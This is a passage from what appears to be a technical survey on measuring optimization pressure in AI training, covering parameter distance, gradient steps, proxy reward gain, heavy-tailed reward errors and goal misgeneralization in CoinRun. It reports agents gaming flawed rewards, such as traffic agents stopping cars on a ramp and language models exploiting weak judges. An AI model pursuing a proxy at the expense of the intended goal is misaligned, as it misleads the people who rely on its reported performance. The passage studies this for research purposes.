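A fixed tolerance is also a poor fit for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually store these weights, because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Zhu and colleagues recounted the changed weights with a tolerance that scales in the same way, on a partly different and more recent set of models. They found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning between 81% and 99%. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but its updates look less sparse than they did under the fixed tolerance.

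Rounding explains much of the remaining sparsity. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% have the same bfloat16 value afterwards. Bfloat16 rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would need to move by about 0.00008, but one step at a typical learning rate moves it by about 0.000003. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes add up until the rounded value changes. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the update to the precise copy can be nearly dense while the update to the rounded copy looks 99% sparse. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically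 and the sparsity disappeared.

This counts against the explanation by Mukherjee and colleagues that most weights are never touched. Rounding may not fully explain the sparsity, though. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The sets of weights changed in these runs overlapped more than chance would predict. When the researchers scrambled a layer's internal arrangement without altering what the network computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance level. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates and that rounding makes the updates look sparser than they are.

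The source of the training data also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even supervised fine-tuning changed about 9% of a model's weights when the model was trained on its own answers. A direct alignment algorithm changed more than 90% when the data were unlike the model's own responses. The narrow fine-tuning used to study emergent misalignment usually relies on examples the model didn't write, so we would expect a dense update even if the optimization were weak.

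Rank has a similar weakness because it counts every direction of change equally, however small the change. Stable rank corrects for this by dividing the sum of the squared singular values (the sizes of the change along each independent direction) by the square of the largest one, so directions with little change add little to the result. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, GRPO's update had a stable rank of 60, compared with 1,100 for evolution strategies. An update can therefore be nearly full rank and still have most of its size in a few dozen directions.

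The share of weights changed and the stable rank don't always rise together either, so whether the changes seem to keep spreading out during training can depend on which one is measured. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) follows two runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. During supervised fine-tuning, the share of weights changed rose from 57% to 71% and the median stable rank from 15 to 28. During on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own responses, the share rose from 24% to 30% while the stable rank stayed between 6 and 7.

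### Weight change as a predictor of forgetting

In the small image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. The sum of the absolute changes was the worst predictor. The spectral norm (the largest singular value of the change) explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some networks whose weights changed only slightly forgot more than others whose weights changed a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues did not list a result for the Euclidean norm.

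They also tried a Euclidean norm weighted by the Fisher matrix, and it too explained only 58%. They computed the matrix on inputs from the old task, so for small weight changes, the approximation above implies that this norm should track how much the network's answers on that task changed, and therefore how much it forgot. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold. If so, weighting by sensitivity makes parameter distance a reliable measure of forgetting only when that distance is short.

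### Methods that leave the weights alone

Best-of-n sampling has a parameter distance of zero for any n, because it doesn't change the weights. The same weights produced both winning answers to the riddle, the sponge at n = 10 and the tornado of debris at n = 1,000. In-context examples don't change the weights either, so the distance is also zero when bad examples in a prompt make a model misaligned. It is zero again for the DeepMind language model that learned a task from its prompt and then asked redundant questions, which is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.

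Parameter distance assigns zero pressure to some cases of both goal misgeneralization and reward overoptimization. It can't support the claim that misgeneralization needs less pressure than overoptimization, because if the gold reward peaks at a distance of zero, a wrong goal can't appear at a smaller distance.

Best-of-n selection optimizes a model's outputs without changing its weights, so the distance moved is zero. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, the weights move. Mukherjee and colleagues measured two models trained in a similar way, on their own answers after a filter had removed the bad ones. One had changed 9% of its weights, and the other, which went through repeated rounds of filtering and training, had changed 31%. Distance in parameter space therefore registers the pressure from selection only after the model has been trained on the results.

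### Where the comparison is fair

Parameter distance is most useful for runs that start from the same checkpoint and train the same weights, because network size and starting point are then the same. Distances were still misleading in an experiment by Hoy and colleagues that met both conditions, so the runs should also share an optimizer and a number format. If a model is fine-tuned on 500 examples of insecure code and the run is then repeated with 5,000, the two distances show fairly well how much further the larger dataset moved the weights. The reported finding that broad misalignment needs a smaller weight norm than narrow misalignment also comes from a comparison within one model.

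Distance moved in parameter space reflects only where a run ended up relative to its start, so it misses updates that cancel out along the way. In one model that Mukherjee and colleagues followed through training, about 8% of the weights received such updates. Two runs can also move the same distance in different directions. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), models trained by supervised fine-tuning tend to move in shared directions, while those trained by reinforcement learning move in directions that differ from model to model.

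## Gradient steps and number of examples

The distance between two checkpoints doesn't account for updates that cancel each other. A count of gradient steps includes them, and training software keeps that count automatically. At each step, the software runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the average error (or raise the average reward), and changes the weights slightly in that direction. The count doesn't show how large each change was or how many examples it was based on.

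### What a step count leaves out

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of low-rank adapters, uses this approximation to estimate how many steps an adapter needs to move well away from its initial values.

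Suppose two runs train the same 4-billion-weight model with Adam for 1,000 steps each.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 8 | 512 |
| Examples processed | 8,000 | 512,000 |
| Distance if every step goes the same way | 63 | 632 |
| Distance if steps go in random directions | 2 | 20 |

The distance a run moves grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number if their directions are random, because random steps mostly cancel. Real runs fall somewhere in between. Large batches average out some of the noise in the gradient, so Run 2's steps probably point in more similar directions than Run 1's do. Run 2 processes 64 times as many examples as Run 1 in the same number of steps and could move about 300 times as far.

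A step also has a different effect if the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter instead. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter was about 10 times the best rate for training all the weights, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. One of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero, and until it grows, changes to the other have almost no effect. Early steps therefore change the model less than later ones, even at a constant learning rate.

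In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised its accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. For each parameter count they tested, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best. This makes the performance comparison fair, but a step in one run can be far larger than a step in another.

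These differences affect published comparisons of overoptimization. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model judging its answers and supplying the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In a second version, the trained model also played a critic who attacked each solution before the judge decided, and accuracy stayed high for many more steps. But this version used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Plotting both versions against steps may therefore exaggerate how much more pressure the debate version could withstand. Debate also reached a slightly higher peak accuracy (74.7% against 72.6%), and this comparison doesn't depend on counting steps.

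### How KL grows with steps

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments without a KL penalty, KL from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d = √KL grew roughly in proportion to steps. If the first 100 steps produce 1 nat of KL, 1,000 steps produce about 100 nats, and the last 100 of those steps account for about 19 of them. Each block of 100 steps adds about the same amount to d.

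The approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ suggests why KL can grow quadratically with the number of steps. If successive steps push the weights in a consistent direction, the weight change δ grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL grows with the square of that number. If the steps go in random directions, KL grows only linearly. Quadratic growth therefore suggests that the updates mostly pointed in similar directions, although the approximation is reliable only for small weight changes.

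The training algorithm also affects how quickly KL from the starting policy grows. PPO, which Gao and colleagues used, implicitly penalises each new policy for differing from a recent one, which slows this growth even without an explicit KL penalty. They observed that the implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

With a strong enough explicit penalty, KL levelled off. A policy that maximises average reward minus λ times KL has a definite stopping point, where the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/λ) and rescaled so that the total is 1. If rewards under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that point lies at a KL of

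σ² / (2λ²).

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is 2 nats. Once the policy reaches that value, another 1,000 steps add almost no pressure by this measure, whereas without a penalty they could add hundreds of nats.

The levelling off depends on always measuring the penalty from the same policy. Some developers instead replace the reference policy with the newly trained one after each epoch (a pass through the data). *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, analyses this practice, assuming that the reward stays fixed and every epoch reaches its exact optimum. Each epoch then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ) again. In the normal example, KL from the original policy after K epochs is K² times its value after one epoch, so five epochs produce 50 nats instead of 2. KL therefore grows quadratically with epochs, as it did earlier with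 steps, even though the penalty coefficient stays the same.

Overoptimization can begin at very different steps even in runs with the same training settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the runs differed only in which judge they used. With a weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. A 300-step limit would have stopped the weak-judge run too late and cut the strong-judge run short unnecessarily.

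### Ways to count examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 500 customer-service replies of 200 tokens each, passing through them four times with a batch size of 20. The run has 500 unique examples, 2,000 example presentations, 400,000 training tokens (counting repeats) and 100 gradient steps. A paper could report any of these four numbers as the amount of training.

In reinforcement learning, the number of examples depends on whether one counts questions or attempts to answer them. According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That comes to about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, and 5.3 million attempts. Best-of-n sampling uses no training examples for the policy, however many responses it draws. A count of examples includes bad examples in a prompt, which a step count omits.

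Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on new examples helped more than repeating old ones. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons barely improved the validation loss over one pass (0.684 against 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693), and the gold reward after optimization didn't change. One pass through 8,000 comparisons took the same number of steps as the four passes, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold reward substantially.

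Repetition works differently for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. As Morris and colleagues note, the policy writes new answers each time it returns to a question, so every pass produces new attempts to score. With the same batch size and number of steps, a policy trained on a fifth of the questions sees each one five times as often but makes the same number of attempts overall. A small dataset is therefore weak evidence of low optimization pressure unless the paper also reports the number of passes.

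The effect of more examples also depends on which model they train. More comparisons for the reward model make the proxy more accurate and delay overoptimization, which is why the sensible KL budget grows with log M in the law proposed by Aouad and colleagues. More episodes for the policy usually mean more optimization against that proxy. A reported count of 100,000 examples could refer to either, and the two affect the risk in opposite directions.

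### How much one example teaches

A demonstration gives the model a target for every token of an answer. How much the model can learn from it depends on how well the model already predicts those tokens. One measure of this is the surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

Take two 20-token replies to a customer. The model gives each token of the first reply a probability of 0.9, so the surprise is

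20 × (−log 0.9) ≈ 2.1 nats.

The second reply contains three tokens, in a phrase refusing a refund, to which the model gives a probability of only 0.01 each. It predicts the other 17 as well as before, so the surprise is

17 × (−log 0.9) + 3 × (−log 0.01) ≈ 15.6 nats.

Both replies count as one example and 20 tokens, but the second is more than seven times as surprising as the first. A reply's surprise equals the KL divergence between the starting policy and a policy that always gives that reply, which is 2.1 nats for the first reply and 15.6 for the second.

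A model's surprise at its training data falls as it learns, so it learns less from later passes than from the first. Thinking Machines points out that the total surprise over the first pass is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise a dataset, typically about 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token for language models.

An episode of reinforcement learning may return only one number for a whole answer. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit, which it reaches only when the two outcomes are equally likely. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time gets about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, and one that never succeeds gets none. Thinking Machines estimates that training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. At 1 bit per token, 320 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would supply the same amount.

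*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues against concluding from this accounting that a reinforcement-learning episode exerts far less pressure than a demonstration. Most of the information in a demonstration concerns details such as wording, while all the information in a reward concerns success at the task. The essay adds that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, provided the pretrained model is already close to the rewarded behaviour.

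The results from Morris and colleagues fit this argument. With 13 trained parameters, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on the maths problems and reinforcement learning reached 91%. They suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to store irrelevant details along with useful ones, because the demonstrations don't mark which details are useful. They acknowledge that the size of the gain may be specific to Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems.

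The essay assumes that the reward measures what people want. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the same focused signal also pushes the model towards the proxy's errors. Optimization pressure depends on how much of the training signal pushes towards the objective, but counting bits only shows how much the signal could specify.

### Capability at a fixed number of steps

A more capable system may optimize further in the same number of steps. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave an early demonstration with agents trained in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They defined optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and described it as depending on model size, training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. They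 varied model size in all four environments and each of the other factors in only one.

As models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies tested. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly once models passed a certain size. One task involved cars merging onto a highway, where the true goal was short journeys and the proxy was high average speed. Small models slowed the traffic slightly and merged. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. This raised both the average speed and the average journey time.

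Other kinds of capability mattered too. When Pan and colleagues gave traffic agents of a fixed size finer control over their acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Neither a step count nor the proxy reward would have shown that change.

Longer training and larger models had different effects, however. Larger models did not lower the true reward on either of the Atari proxies, but longer training on an Atari proxy did, after an initial period in which the proxy and true rewards both rose. The comparisons between sizes may also be confounded. Pan and colleagues took most of their training settings from existing code, but not the learning rates, so the runs may have differed in more than size.

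Policy size has had much less effect in language-model experiments. Gao and colleagues compared two policies, one five times the size of the other, and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward and almost the same KL at the peak. The larger policy had moved less far in KL after the same number of steps, although the researchers had thought it might exploit the proxy faster. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy is mainly a better model of the human demonstrations it started from, which gives it no advantage in exploiting a reward model.

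Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They took the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited to a policy since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. For all three sizes, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Among the models that Rafailov and colleagues trained directly on preferences, the smallest overoptimized first, which is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues would predict.

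The range of sizes may explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, starting from very small networks. In the merging task, the policy they used as an example of acceptable behaviour had just four hidden units. A network that small may be unable to represent the exploit, however long it trains. The language models differed in size by a factor of about five, and pretraining had probably made even the smallest capable of the simple exploits that fool a reward model. If so, size matters mainly until a policy is large enough to carry out the exploit, and a 32-billion-parameter model might still manage a harder exploit that a 7-billion-parameter model could not.

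## Proxy reward gained

Since some models get further than others in the same number of steps, one could ignore the steps and measure how far each model got. The proxy reward gained is

average proxy reward of the new policy − average proxy reward of the starting policy,

with the same reward function scoring both policies on the same prompts. The measure ignores any change that doesn't affect the reward. In the customer-service example, Team A's new tone added 20 nats of KL but gained only 0.2, against 1.5 for Team B's apologies.

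### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative measure of how much optimization has taken place, because both of their methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, directly optimize it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Early on, though, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Because the two methods do not follow a single curve, proxy gain does not capture everything relevant about optimization pressure.

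KL is a better measure of optimization pressure than proxy gain in one comparison. At a given KL, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. The penalised policy would therefore count as having undergone more pressure if pressure were measured by proxy gain.

The proxy gain is also hard to work out from the KL. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. For best-of-n, it looked linear in d = √KL, but a straight line fitted it poorly. If a study reports only KL, readers therefore have to guess the proxy gain.

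### Rewards have no natural unit

Suppose Team B's reward model gives the starting policy an average score of 2 and the trained policy an average score of 3.5. Adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 wouldn't change which policy is best. The added 100 cancels when we subtract the averages, but the multiplication turns a gain of 1.5 into 15.

Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies so that the difference between two scores gave a realistic probability that the gold model would prefer the higher-scoring response. On that scale, a difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Points in a video game can't be interpreted this way, so comparing across settings requires a more general way to put rewards on a common scale.

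One option is to divide the gain by the standard deviation of the reward under the starting policy. If those rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. On this scale, the earlier limit on what a policy can gain within K nats is √(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that a limit of this kind holds whenever the reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. At n = 1,000, the KL is 5.9 nats and the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, so best-of-n gains nearly as much as any policy could at that KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites similar results for bounded rewards, where best-of-n comes close to the best policy for its KL as n grows.

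The standard deviation is a poor unit for measuring gains when the starting policy nearly always gets the same reward. Suppose an untrained agent wins one game level in 100, with a reward of 1 per win, and learns to win them all. Its gain is 9.9 standard deviations. If it had started by winning one level in 10,000, the gain would be 100 standard deviations, although the final agent is the same and the average reward has risen by almost the same amount.

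Another option is to divide by the achievable maximum. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, rescale rewards so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They can do this because their problems are small enough to solve exactly, whereas nobody knows the highest score a large reward model would give to any possible text. The bottom of the scale is also a problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers a measure that compares each outcome with the worst one, and points out that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measured optimization arbitrarily small. Scaling from 0 to 1 has the same weakness. If a game designer adds a trap that subtracts a million points, every ordinary gain becomes a negligible share of the range, even if no agent ever falls into it.

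Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, avoids units altogether by using only the ranking of outcomes. He measures optimization in bits, as

−log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. For a language model, the score depends heavily on how we weight the possible outcomes. If we weight all strings of letters equally, readable replies are so improbable that a pretrained model would score thousands of bits before the optimization of interest began. If we instead weight outcomes by their probability under the starting policy, the bits measure how rarely that policy would have done at least as well.

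For the best of 1,000 responses, a typical winner is in the top thousandth, which gives

−log₂ (1/1,000) ≈ 10 bits.

The exact average is slightly higher, because a winner is sometimes much rarer than that. It equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 nats (10.8 bits). A single draw involves no selection, but the same formula gives it 1 nat (1.4 bits). Subtracting this leaves 9.4 bits due to selection.

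Bits stay the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order, but they don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that the second-best of three outcomes ought to count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Bits are also hard to estimate for a policy that has moved far from the starting policy. The starting policy would match a 20-bit response about once in a million draws, so estimating its bits by sampling takes millions of draws.

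The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. The table compares two hypothetical cases, the best of 1,000 customer-service replies and the game-playing agent that starts by winning one level in 100.

| | Best of 1,000 replies | Game-playing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the start | Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | Wins 1% of levels |
| Reward at the end | Mean 3.62 | Wins 100% of levels |
| Gain in its own units | 1.62 points | 0.99 wins per level |
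| Gain in standard deviations | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Gain as a share of the possible range | Unknown | 99% |
| Bits | 10.8 | 6.6 |

The agent underwent three times as much pressure as the replies if we count standard deviations, but less pressure if we count bits.

All these scales measure the result, not how hard it was to reach. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as far more bits of optimization. Similarly, an agent in an easy game can gain all the available reward after very little training.

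### Large gains at almost no KL

The limit of √(2K) standard deviations assumes that very high rewards are very rare. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one strange response a reward of 100,000, while all other rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The starting policy produces the strange response once in 10 billion draws. If training raises its probability to 1% and leaves the other responses in the same proportions, the KL divergence is

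0.01 × log (0.01 / 10⁻¹⁰) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.17 nats.

The optimization pressure is very large when measured in points or standard deviations, but small in nats or bits. The average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 points, or roughly 700 standard deviations, even when the standard deviation includes the strange response. Under a normal distribution, 0.17 nats would allow a rise of at most 0.6 standard deviations. The average in bits rises by only about 0.3, because 99% of the responses are as ordinary as before.

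Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such cases exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. They construct a policy that gives these rewards a total probability of c/t. This raises the average by about c, since each of them is worth at least t. If S(t) is their probability under the starting policy, the KL is at most about

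(c/t) × log (1/S(t)).

If S(t) = 1/t², this is 2c × (log t)/t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. A policy can therefore gain any amount c with an arbitrarily small KL. If S(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the expression equals c for every t, so moving to rarer rewards doesn't reduce the KL needed for the gain. Kwa and colleagues also show that with light tails (those that fall at least as fast as some exponential), the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

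This matters for overoptimization when the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can get a very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet have no more true reward than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, relaxing the KL penalty increases the true reward without limit.

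A catastrophic policy behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time, so it could be hard to detect from its behavior. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that preceded the paper, objected that the extreme rewards would be obvious outliers during training. The objection was accepted as fair, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult" in the post. In such a case, a developer who logged the proxy reward would be more likely to notice the problem than one who watched only the KL.

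Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed rewards. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward, unlike the strange response, which gains a lot of reward with a small KL divergence.

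These tests are limited because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light tails also don't guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, which Kwa and colleagues' theorem rules out for independent light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of the true reward, so responses the proxy overrated also tended to be bad. According to the forum post, heavy tails are likely to be more common outside chat, for instance in financial returns or when an agent exploits a bug in a physics simulator and scores thousands of times the normal reward. A chatbot and a game-playing agent may therefore have rewards with very different tails, and KL and proxy gain are most likely to give conflicting results in such comparisons.

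### Pressure in small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues studied much simpler systems, in which they could compute the best policy for any reward. Their agents move between a limited number of states, such as the squares of a grid, by choosing from a few actions. In one of their two training methods, the agent maximises the proxy reward plus α times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choices. They define optimization pressure as

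λ = e^(−α).

As α falls from a very large value toward zero, the agent goes from acting almost at random to approaching the best policy for the proxy, and λ rises from near 0 toward 1. The other method also uses α to control how randomly the agent acts. In both methods, the proxy reward rises with λ. But λ also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 would make the agent less random at the same α.

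In each experiment, Karwowski and colleagues drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from accurate to poor. They also varied the size and type of environment, for a total of 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as λ increased. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so we can't infer from it how often a proxy that people designed would fail.

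Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a shape with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in one direction across it. An optimizer starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, both rewards rise at first. When the optimizer hits a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward even though the proxy is still rising.

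This leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. On a stretch at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The true reward's direction is at most φ + θ away from that stretch, so the true reward is sure to rise as long as φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

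The optimizer should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, it stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. The rule depends on the current rate of gain, not on the total gain or distance.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss is high because the rule stops optimization as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy might start to fall, even if most of these functions would keep rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but if the developer underestimates θ, the rule may not prevent the fall. Calculating how often a policy visits each state also takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

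### Why misgeneralization has no comparable gain

For overoptimization, we can look up how much proxy reward the policy had gained when the gold reward peaked. Goal misgeneralization in the strict sense has no such point. The training reward is correct, so the proxy and gold rewards are equal in the training environment, and the gold reward can't fall while the proxy rises. The wrong goal shows only in a different environment.

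We can still compute how much training reward the agent gained, but we can learn little about its goal from the result. The dog that learned to go to the kitchen door and another dog that learned to come when called both earn every treat in training, so if they started equally badly, their gains are identical. The gain must also be fairly large, since goal misgeneralization requires competence and the agent becomes competent by learning to earn reward. Goal misgeneralization therefore usually looks like a high-pressure failure when we measure the gain as a share of the achievable maximum. But most of that pressure may have gone into learning to play the game at all, which an agent with the right goal would also have needed to do.

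One could instead write the wrong goal down as a reward, such as a point for reaching the kitchen door, and measure how much that reward rose during training. But the owner never rewarded the dog for reaching the door as such, and nobody could have chosen this reward before the dog failed. Several other rewards, such as a point for standing on the doormat, would have fitted the training equally well.

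The heavy-tail results don't help here either, because *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* distinguishes the failure it describes from inner misalignment, in which a system's learned goal differs from its training objective. In the failure the paper describes, heavy-tailed error makes the training objective itself wrong.

### Training loss as a substitute

Narrow fine-tuning usually has no reward, only a loss, which is the average surprise per token in the demonstrations. The fall in this loss is the closest equivalent to proxy reward gained. For example, the customer-service reply with three unlikely tokens had a total surprise of 15.6 nats. If training raises the probability of each of those tokens from 0.01 to 0.9, the total falls by 13.5 nats to 2.1, or by about 0.7 nats per token.

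Loss reduction has a natural unit and measures progress on what training optimizes. It is a reasonable measure of optimization pressure for two runs that start from the same model and use the same data. If the runs pass through the data several times, held-out loss is a better measure, because a model can keep reducing its training loss by memorising particular answers.

Comparisons between datasets are harder. A model trained on insecure code may reduce its loss mainly by learning the layout and naming style of the examples, and only slightly by learning the security holes. Even an ideal model can't predict every word of a varied dataset, and we don't know how low its loss could go, so we can't express the reduction as a share of the achievable maximum.

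A low loss also doesn't show whether a model learned the right goal or a wrong one that fits the training data. If option A is correct for every training question, a model that works out the answers and a model that always picks A can both reach zero loss. Because the loss covers only the training examples, experiments are needed to determine whether broad misalignment grows as the loss on narrow bad examples falls.

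Training loss is hardest to use for overoptimization. Best-of-n sampling has no training loss. Reinforcement learning with PPO has one, but the algorithm keeps recalculating it from new responses, and it need not fall as the policy improves. Direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize, and they do minimise a loss on fixed data, but that loss depends on how strongly the model favours one response over another, not on how well it predicts a demonstration. A fall of 0.1 therefore means different things in direct alignment and in training on demonstrations. In-context examples are easier to include, even though they involve no training. One can measure how far the model's loss on each new example in the prompt falls as earlier examples accumulate.

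## Scoring game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

Game-playing agents have an explicit reward and a step count, so they are easier to score than models trained on demonstrations. The most studied example of goal misgeneralization comes from the video game CoinRun.

### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward, and collecting it ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin.

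The agent might have learned to reach the end wall or simply to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same network had learned different wrong goals.

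An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so how often it gets the coin means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple rule that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving diagonally down and right. The gap is too large to be due to chance in which levels were chosen, but the researchers think the agent was probably just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

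A better baseline is the same agent with the coin made invisible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports this test in a replication that used a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. The agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on the original agent. The main finding still holds in all three experiments.

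### Scores on the five measures

The original agent had the same training budget as the one in the 2023 replication: 100,000 levels and 200 million timesteps. A timestep is one action in the game, not one gradient step. Langosco and colleagues list three passes over each batch of experience, in minibatches of 2,048 timesteps, which implies about 293,000 gradient steps. (Their listed number of minibatches per pass would instead give about 73,000 if all 256 parallel games fed one batch.)

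| Measure | CoinRun agent | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 73,000 to 293,000 | High |
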